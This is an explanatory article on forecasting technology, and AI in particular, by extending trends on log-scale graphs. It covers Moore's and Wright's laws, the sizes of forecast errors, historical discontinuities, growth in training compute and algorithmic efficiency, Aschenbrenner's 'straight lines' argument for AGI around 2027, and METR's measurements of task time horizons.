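# Trend extrapolation and "straight lines on graphs" in forecasting AI

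## How technology trends are extrapolated, and how accurate that has been

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by assuming that it will keep changing as it has so far. In artificial intelligence (AI), the quantity is usually the computing power used to train a model, a score on a test, or the length of the tasks a model can complete, and the forecast is usually a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic scale. The method is older than AI. Engineers and economists have applied it to aircraft, computer chips and solar panels, which have long enough records to show how well it works.

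On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Suppose a machine performs one calculation per second and its speed doubles every year. After ten years it performs 1,024 per second. On an ordinary axis, the first five years look almost flat and the curve appears to rise suddenly near the end. On a logarithmic axis, every year adds the same height, so the points form a straight line. The growth follows y = y₀ × 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time, and taking logarithms gives log y = log y₀ + (t/T) log 2, a straight line whose slope depends only on T. Forecasters also count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. One order of magnitude is about 3.3 doublings, so the machine's speed grows by roughly three orders of magnitude in a decade. A logarithmic scale makes growth easy to read, but it also makes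 errors look small, because a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two appears the same short distance from the true value whether that value is ten or ten million.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) argues that forecasters can extrapolate long-run cost trends without knowing what causes them. The reasons costs rise or fall in a given year differ between technologies, but the long-run trends tend to be consistent. Experts who know the causes can still be badly wrong. For several decades, their forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. Farmer and Lafond do not reject expert opinion, but they point out that its accuracy is very hard to assess, whereas anyone can test a mechanical rule on past data.

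### Moore's law

The best-known trend of this kind began with a short magazine article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, considered how many components a chip should carry to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the chip and its package over more parts, but it also makes a larger share of the chips faulty. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip, and that number had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much in the next ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He had drawn the line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*.

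Moore's extrapolation of annual doubling held, which is remarkable given that it projected a thousandfold increase from five data points. In the *1995 SPIE Speech*, he judged that the most complex commercial chips of 1965 to 1975 "scatter pretty well" along the predicted line.

In 1975 Moore lengthened the expected doubling time from one year to two. The newer data included more microprocessors, which packed their components less densely than memory chips did. Over ten years, annual doubling multiplies a quantity by 1,024, while two-year doubling multiplies it by 32. Mollick (2006) finds it curious, given this history, that people have described Moore's law as "the only stable ruler" on which companies can rely. Moore was less successful in predicting when the trend would end. The 1975 paper put the limits at around 1985, according to the chip encyclopedia WikiChip, but in 1995, with nearly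 five million transistors on an Intel Pentium, Moore concluded that no end was near.

"Moore's law" now has two meanings. In the narrow sense, it means that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Economists use it more generally for the claim that a technology improves exponentially with time, whatever the rate.

The chip trend may have been so regular partly because it was well known. Chip companies used it to guide long-term planning and set research targets (*Moore's law*), and the Computer History Museum calls the prediction a "self-fulfilling prophecy". In *Does Reality Drive Straight Lines On Graphs*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) asks why a major advance in chipmaking, such as the new form of photolithography of 1980, leaves no visible mark on the graph. One possible explanation is that companies adjust their effort to stay on schedule. When one line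 of research goes well, they relax elsewhere, and when they fall behind, they spend more until they catch up. The number of transistors then rises smoothly, while the effort behind it, which the graph doesn't show, rises and falls. If so, anyone who extends the line is also assuming that companies will keep spending whatever it takes to stay on it. Published targets are unlikely to explain every such trend, though. The costs of beer and gas pipelines have also fallen roughly exponentially, only more slowly, and it seems doubtful that brewers were following published targets.

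### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described a regularity in which the calendar plays no part. The cost of an aeroplane fell with the number that the factory had already built:

C(x) = C(1) × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production and w is a constant. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If the cost falls by 20% per doubling, then 2^(−w) = 0.8 and w is about 0.32. After ten doublings, when the factory has built 1,024 aeroplanes, the cost is about 11% of its original level (0.8^10 = 0.107). RAND's *An Airframe Production Function*, a study of this relationship in the aircraft industry, calls it the "Eighty Per Cent Curve", after the share of the cost that remains at each doubling, and the "Minus One-third Curve", after the exponent.

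According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, Wright's conjecture concerned only a given model of aeroplane from a given plant. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, says that Wright took care not to call the result a learning curve and offered three possible explanations for it. Later writers extended the formula to whole industries, where both designs and factories change, and often took it to mean that people learn by doing. Defence analysts still routinely use such curves to estimate manufacturing costs, according to Ahern and Ritschel (2025).

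The two laws give the same forecast for many technologies, even though one makes progress depend on time and the other on production. Suppose cost falls exponentially, C = B × e^(−mt), and cumulative production grows exponentially, x = A × e^(gt). Eliminating t leaves cost proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g. For example, if cumulative production doubles every three years and cost falls by 20% per doubling, then cost also falls by 20% every three years, and nobody can tell from the data which law is at work.

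Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production stops growing. If the same industry freezes its yearly output, its cumulative production at that point equals about 4.3 years of output at the frozen rate. The next doubling of cumulative production therefore takes 4.3 years, the one after that 8.7 and the third 17.3. After about 30 years, Wright's law predicts that these three doublings will have cut the cost to 51% of its level at the freeze. Moore's law, which depends only on time, predicts 11%.

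Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the laws on 62 technologies, using 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to data from before a chosen past year and comparing its forecast with what happened. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The gap between them was about a tenth as large as the differences in predictability between technologies. The two laws performed similarly because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of w clustered tightly around m/g. The comparison therefore could not settle which law is right. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that settling it would take enough examples of production that did not grow exponentially, which their database lacked.

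Whether production causes costs to fall matters to anyone who wants to change the future as well as predict it. For example, subsidising solar panels to make them cheap works only if producing more of them lowers their cost. Causation may also run the other way, since a cheaper product sells more. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) again found the two laws about equally accurate, this time on 51 products. They cite research in which technologies improved considerably with little or no accumulated production. For a forecast of business as usual, they regard the simple time trend as just as good and more convenient.

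### How large the errors are

Neither law by itself tells a forecaster how wrong the forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond set out to measure this on 53 technologies, among them transistors, DNA sequencing, polyester fibre and milk. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Farmer and Lafond model the log of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. A drift of −0.10 means that the cost tends to fall by about 10% a year. Shocks are permanent, so if one raises the cost, the trend continues from the higher level. A more common method is to fit a line through all the data and treat departures from it as temporary, so the forecast returns to the line immediately. Nagy and colleagues did this, so their forecast for solar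 electricity began with a sudden drop from the last recorded price. Farmer and Lafond found that their model gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

The likely error follows in a few steps. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead from the latest cost. Two things can go wrong:

- The estimated drift is off. An average of m independent shocks has variance K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the estimate by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², so this part contributes K²τ²/m.
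- New shocks arrive. There are τ of them, each with variance K², and together they contribute K²τ.

Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the variances add up to K²(τ + τ²/m).

With 15 years of data, a forecast 10 years ahead and yearly noise of 0.15 (the figure for solar panels), the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/15) = 0.375. Its square root, 0.61, is the typical error in the natural logarithm of the cost, so the typical error in the cost itself is a factor of e^0.61, or about 1.8, in either direction. A drift of −0.10 a year would cut the cost to 37% of its starting level over the 10 years, so a one-standard-deviation range runs from 20% to 68%. The forecaster can be fairly confident that the cost will fall, but much less confident about how far.

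In this formula, a longer record reduces the error from the uncertain slope. When the forecast horizon τ equals the record length m, the two contributions to the error are equal, and at longer horizons the uncertain slope contributes more. Noise varies widely between technologies, and Farmer and Lafond were surprised to find that the fastest-improving ones are also the noisiest. For DRAM memory chips, K is 0.38, and the same calculation gives a typical error of a factor of 4.7. That is a large error, but DRAM's trend over ten years amounts to a factor of about 90.

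To test the theory, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from every possible starting year in their data, reaching up to 20 years ahead and estimating the drift from only five yearly changes each time. They divided each error by the technology's own estimated noise so that they could pool results for products as different as milk and transistors. The errors grew with the forecast horizon τ much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, even after allowing for the difficulty of estimating the noise K from five numbers.

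To fix this, Farmer and Lafond allowed for autocorrelation, meaning that part of one year's shock carries over into the next. The shock becomes n(t) = v(t) + θ × v(t−1), where the v's are independent and θ sets the size of the carry-over. With θ = 0.63, the theory matched the observed errors well across nearly the whole range of horizons. This change widens the range around the central forecast but leaves the forecast itself the same. In the example above, the typical error rises from a factor of 1.8 to about 2.3. There is some doubt about the value 0.63, because Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit the same errors it explains, and estimates from the individual technologies average only about 0.25. They defend it as a single number fitted to more than 6,000 forecasts. The forecasts also showed some sign of bias, since real progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than predicted,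 although few technologies had long enough records to test this.

Farmer and Lafond then applied the method to solar modules, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980 and stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their central forecast was that the price would keep falling at that rate, reaching about 15 cents by 2030. They gave a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. With their correction, a typical error over those 17 years is a factor of about 2.8, so a 2030 price anywhere from 5 to 42 cents would be unsurprising.

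### Jumps away from the trend

A random walk with normally distributed shocks almost never produces a single enormous leap. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, searched the history of technology to find out how often such leaps happen, because a sudden jump in AI would leave people less time to prepare than steady progress would. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

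The researchers measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The increase of 200 is 100 years of progress made in five, so the invention arrived 95 years early. The researchers called a jump large if it came to at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point fell outside it. Ten events met both criteria in at least one trend. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. But the researchers found no jump of even ten years in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in the energy of particle accelerators.

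Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large and robust jump somewhere in their history. But the average rate was only about 0.001 jumps per trend per year, or roughly a 1% chance per decade. Of all new data points, 1.4% were such jumps. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), AI Impacts therefore treats the base rate as low and asks whether there are special reasons to expect a jump in AI.

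Two features of the method affect how far that rate applies to a fast-moving field. First, the method measures jumps in years of progress. A hundred years of progress is a small change in a field that has hardly moved, but for chips that double every two years it is a factor of 2^50, about a million billion. Almost nothing could count as a large jump in such a trend, and even a ten-year jump would require a sudden 32-fold increase. Second, the number of jumps depends on the curve chosen to represent the trend. The tonnage of Royal Navy warships made eleven jumps of more than ten years if growth is assumed to be linear or exponential, but none if the fitted curve steepens faster than an exponential.

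A trend can also break without a jump, when its growth rate changes. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* remarks that the change in growth rate is often the more basic event, and the jump is only the start of it. After the printing press arrived, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. With or without a jump, a forecaster who had extended the old trend would have been further off every decade.

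### Which trends get into the data

All these studies depend on trends that somebody thought worth recording. A technology that improves for three years and then stalls seldom leaves a long price series. A forecaster who studies only the trends that lasted will overestimate the chance that the next one lasts. Moore's law on its own is weak evidence that other trends will last, since it is famous because it continued.

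Nagy and colleagues partly avoided selection bias by using every series they could find, whether or not it formed a straight line. But they required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data in a constant unit, which excluded products that disappeared early or changed too much to compare.

Farmer and Lafond drew on much the same database but selected more strictly. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. They excluded crude oil, as well as nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen steeply. They based this choice on the complete series, which no forecaster partway through would have had, and hindcasting cannot correct for that. The selection probably does limited harm to estimates of the size of forecast errors, because the formula for the variance is the same whether costs rise or fall. It does more to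 weaken the evidence that a falling cost will keep falling. They observe that a forecast of nuclear power made in 1980 from production data alone would have been far more optimistic than a later one.

AI Impacts selected cases in the opposite direction. Its researchers asked the public for examples of abrupt progress and, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, offered between $50 and $500 for good ones. They collected around ninety suggestions and mostly investigated those that looked promising, so they describe their figures as a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are in similar trends. A reply from the project's side to the essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* gives another reason to think the true rate is lower. A broad area such as robotics contains many separate technologies, and one jump among them is enough to mark the whole area as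 discontinuous. However, the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

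## From computing power to capability: Aschenbrenner's argument

To forecast solar prices, a forecaster can extend the trend in the prices themselves. AI forecasts are usually less direct. Computing power has a long and regular record, but most people want to know when AI will be able to do human work. The forecaster therefore also has to infer what models will be able to do from how much computing power developers use.

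### Matching the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec took this step in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He used the retina, whose computations scientists understand unusually well, to estimate that the human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. Extending the trend in computing power, he projected that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010, and he expected human-level AI at around the same time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later used similar reasoning to predict human-level AI in 2029.

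Supercomputers had reached that speed by 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, explains why in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), through an imaginary conversation with Moravec. He argues that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of only the first. Yudkowsky compares this to a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could work out the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum. Nor can people work out how much computing power an AI needs by measuring the brain's. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows,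 so a well-designed AI might need much less computing power than a brain.

The essay also criticizes a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, which estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to the brain. Cotra gave "transformative AI" a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Defenders of the report replied that such a calculation can bound the date without pinpointing it. They argued that once there is enough computing power to build the AI inefficiently, somebody will probably manage it, and better ideas can only bring the date forward.

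Later events fit this reply fairly well. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander judges that most of Cotra's disputed assumptions have held up but a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Yudkowsky had expected AI sooner than Cotra and seems to have been right about the direction of the error, which matters because a correct upper bound can still be too late to help anyone prepare.

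### How fast training compute grows

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gave forecasters a much steeper line to extend. It estimates how many operations it took to train each of a set of well-known models. The largest of these totals had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, or about 11.5-fold a year. Between 1959 and 2012 the doubling time had been about two years, so extending the older line past 2012 would have given estimates that were far too low.

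The new line did not last either. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the computation in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021. Staying on the line would have taken more than ten doublings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, later estimated long-run growth at four- to fivefold a year. Over six years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies computation by about 2.4 million, while 4.5-fold yearly growth multiplies it by about 8,300. The forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 300, although their slopes, about 1.06 and 0.65 OOMs a year, look fairly similar on a logarithmic graph.

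The trend slowed because its main cause was temporary. Better chips contributed only a little. Most of the growth came from researchers who had used between one and eight chips in 2012–2014, then learned to use many more at once and found the money to pay for them. If the hardware for the largest run cost $5 million in 2018 (OpenAI's estimate was "single digit millions") and a dollar bought twice as much computing power every two years, a developer would have needed about $1.5 trillion of hardware for one run to stay on the line until 2024. OpenAI put the world's yearly hardware budget at $1 trillion. It warned that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term.

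The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Most of this growth still comes from spending. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has risen by only 49% a year since 2023, and multiplying the two gives roughly fivefold growth. The hardware gains have been uneven. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

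### Effective compute

Developers also learn to do more with the same hardware. Forecasters combine the two kinds of progress in one quantity, effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method reaches the same capability as an old one with a tenth of the computation, a training run of 10^25 operations with the new method counts as 10^26 with the old one.

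Estimates of the efficiency gain vary widely. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describes research in which the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds gains of 16- to 60-fold a year, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation between 2023 and 2025. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Over four years, the bottom of Ho's interval compounds to a 16-fold gain and the top to a gain of more than six million-fold.

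A deeper problem with multiplying the two factors is that the gain from a better algorithm can depend on how much computation the developer has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations one at a time from small models and surveyed published results for those they had not tested, but could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the remaining gain appears only at large scale. In their experiments, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, slower growth in computing power would also slow the progress that forecasters attribute to algorithms. But Ho warns that Gundlach and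 colleagues extrapolate their results to a scale about five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments. Ho also suspects that much "algorithmic" progress actually comes from better training data.

### Counting the OOMs

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used these trends to make the best-known forecast of this kind. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of *Situational Awareness*, he calls it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is his definition of AGI. He writes that accepting this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph", and on algorithmic progress he advises readers to "trust the trendline".

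Aschenbrenner starts with the progress between two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, because it could barely put together a few plausible sentences, and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Over those four years, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. If it grows about as much again in the next four years, he expects another leap of the same size, from the level of a high-school student to that of an expert.

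To estimate the next four years, Aschenbrenner extends the trends in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, each growing by about half an OOM a year. The best data on algorithmic efficiency come from image recognition between 2012 and 2021. He then adds "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Examples include training on human feedback, letting the model reason step by step, and giving it tools such as a web browser.

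| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs |
| Unhobbling | from raw model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

Each trend adds half an OOM a year, so together they add four OOMs in four years, a 10,000-fold increase. That is less than the 4.5 to 6 OOMs behind the earlier leap. Aschenbrenner's best guess is about five OOMs, or 100,000-fold, which falls within that range. Reaching five would require three OOMs instead of two from either computing power or algorithms. For computing power, three OOMs would mean a cluster of chips costing over $100 billion. Aschenbrenner considers this plausible and two OOMs very likely.

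Epoch AI's newer estimates are higher. Fivefold yearly growth in training compute adds 0.7 OOMs a year, and Ho's estimate of tenfold yearly software progress adds one more, for a total of 6.8 OOMs in four years. With Ho's full interval for software, the total ranges from 4 to 9.6 OOMs. The totals are not strictly comparable with Aschenbrenner's, since Ho's estimate includes later stages of training that Aschenbrenner partly counts as unhobbling.

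### From OOMs to abilities

Even if the sum is right, it only gives a quantity of effective compute. Aschenbrenner tries to convert this into ability through the comparison with schoolchildren, which he admits is "highly imperfect". If equal numbers of OOMs produce equal leaps, the step from preschooler to high-school student must be as large, on some scale, as the step from high-school student to AI researcher. School ages don't provide that scale, because GPT-4 outscored most high-school students on exams but could not work on a project for a week, as many of them can.

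Aschenbrenner's better evidence is the record of people who underestimated progress. When researchers released MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of them. Professional forecasters expected modest improvement, but models reached 50% within a year and over 90% by 2024. This counts strongly against the sceptics, but it is an awkward example of trusting trendlines, because the creators of MATH had also extrapolated from one. They extended a trend in model size and concluded that simply making models larger would be impractical "if scaling trends continue", but progress came faster than that trend implied.

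Unhobbling has no trendline. Aschenbrenner calls it the hardest of the three to quantify and suggests only that its gains are roughly as large as the others'. For one important case, letting models think for longer, he uses a result from the board game Hex, where 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play could replace one OOM of training. If the same rate applied to language, which nobody knew, a language model that could make good use of 10,000 times as much thinking would gain the equivalent of about three OOMs of training.

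Yet this prediction, which Aschenbrenner did not make by extending a trend line, was one of the essay's most successful. Three months later OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes them as an improvement as large as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later training of a smaller model. Someone who looked only at training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be worse.

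### Data, power and money

Aschenbrenner saw a "very real chance" that a shortage of training data would stall progress. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a large public collection of web text contains about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. Developers can reuse text, but after about 16 passes, further repetition adds almost nothing. Aschenbrenner still expected them to find a way around the problem, for example by having models generate their own training data.

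Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined limits from electric power, chip production, data and the time signals take to travel between chips. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest constraints. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's training. The largest known run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. If training computation grew fivefold a year from there, it would reach the 2030 figure in less than four years.

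Epoch AI still expects current trends to last through 2030, but its own figures show why they cannot last much longer. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, while the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold. If both rates continue, the largest run's share of the world's new AI chips will double every year. Longer training runs can slow this increase for a while, but the share cannot exceed 100%.

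Aschenbrenner agrees that the pace is temporary. In an addendum to the essay, "It's this decade or bust", he expects more than ten OOMs during the 2020s and a "slow slog" after the early 2030s. By then the largest clusters may cost up to $1 trillion, and spending could grow little faster than the economy. Chipmakers will also have used up most of the one-time gains from designing chips specifically for AI.

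This concession is part of the argument for an early date. Aschenbrenner does not claim to know how much effective compute AGI needs, which is the number Yudkowsky said Moravec lacked. He proposes spreading the uncertainty over OOMs instead of over years. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next ten OOMs, and developers cover five of them in four years and then slow to 1.5 per decade, the fastest pace he attributes to Moore's law. Half the probability then falls in the first four years, and the other half is spread over the following 33. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that, by the same reasoning, AGI may be a long way off if it has not arrived when the rapid growth ends.

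### The forecast in late 2026

Aschenbrenner's date, now a year away, has prominent support. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. This standard is more demanding than Aschenbrenner's. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasters all belong to the AI Futures Project, the group that produced the scenario *AI 2027*.

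Their main evidence is a new estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. Aschenbrenner's calculation does not include this effect, because he expected AI to accelerate AI research only after it could do a researcher's job. So the date may turn out right even though progress no longer follows the straight line used to predict it.

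The group's forecasts have also moved a great deal in one year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated programmer had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Such forecasts are hard to check because, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the field lacks both resolved forecasts and independent tests of its most influential models.

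The condition that nobody slows down is already in some doubt. Anthropic has delayed training its next model over safety concerns, according to press reports in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Aschenbrenner also forecast a "drop-in remote worker" that would learn a job as a new employee does, which has not yet arrived. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, but argues that current models still lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work.

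Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about what happens once AI does the research. Kokotajlo thinks progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. Without more chips, that would require AI researchers to keep finding large efficiency gains with a fixed supply of computing power and data, and Erdil sees too little evidence that they could. Gundlach and colleagues' finding supports Erdil here, since algorithms that help mainly at larger scales would be less useful to researchers who cannot scale up.

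## Exponential or S-curve: the length of tasks AI can complete

Effective compute describes what developers put into a model. To find out whether ability also follows a straight line, forecasters need a measure that can keep rising for years. Ordinary benchmarks don't work well for this because their scores stop at 100%. On the MATH benchmark, scores rose from 5% to 50% in the first year. A straight line at that rate would reach 95% a year later and 140% the year after that. The real scores had to flatten, whether AI in general was stalling or speeding up. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

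### How METR measures a time horizon

METR instead measures how long a task a model can complete, since a task can in principle be of any length. The length is the time that a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Two experts who need one hour and four hours therefore make it a two-hour task. METR then runs each model about six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

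log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the length of the task, while h and β are constants that METR estimates for each model. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The constant β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, the model has a 35% chance of completing a two-hour task, and its 80% time horizon is about 12 minutes.

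Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

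When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the longest time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fit the data much better than a linear trend. Extending the exponential gave a horizon of one working month (167 hours) by about 2030.

### A faster trend and a saturated test

In January 2026 METR revised its time-horizon estimates, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. But the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimate fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5.

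The choice of doubling time soon matters. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a revised time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. From there, the horizon would reach about 19 hours in a year if it doubled every 196 days, and about 37 hours if it doubled every 131 days.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and whose earlier brain-based forecast had put transformative AI in the 2050s, published a forecast between these two figures on 14 January 2026. The median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours. Within weeks of the forecast, Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it already felt much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead, so the long-run trend had been a poor guide even one year ahead.

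Nobody can check the new guess with METR's present tasks, because the measure that was meant to escape saturation has become saturated too. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once, so its estimate depended on a few remaining failures. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the length of the others. It now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's plot ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026.

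Longer tasks might not solve the problem. Cotra points out that people can rarely split an hour of debugging between several workers, but they routinely divide a year-long software project into smaller jobs. If models could divide projects well, one that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Its time horizon would then rise abruptly without a matching improvement in the model.

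### Whether the growth is levelling off

An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out exponential, slows after an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling, L:

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

In this formula, t is the date, t₀ is the date of the inflection and k is the early growth rate. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential L × e^(k(t − t₀)). The percentage by which it falls below that exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 10% below at 10% of the ceiling and 50% below at the inflection. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) puts the usual uncertainty in a time horizon at a factor of about two in each direction. A single model's time horizon could therefore be at the inflection and still be consistent with the exponential.

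Early data also provide very little information about the height of the ceiling. Doubling L and moving t₀ later by one doubling time leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. A ceiling 1,000 times higher delays the inflection by only ten doublings, or about 3.6 years at the faster rate. METR gives as a reason for not fitting logistic curves to its trend that small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. It also saw no sign that growth was slowing. But the same ambiguity limits what a good exponential fit can prove. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable curves fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts.

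Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models. They placed its inflection point on 6 June 2025 and concluded that AI capabilities might plausibly plateau soon.

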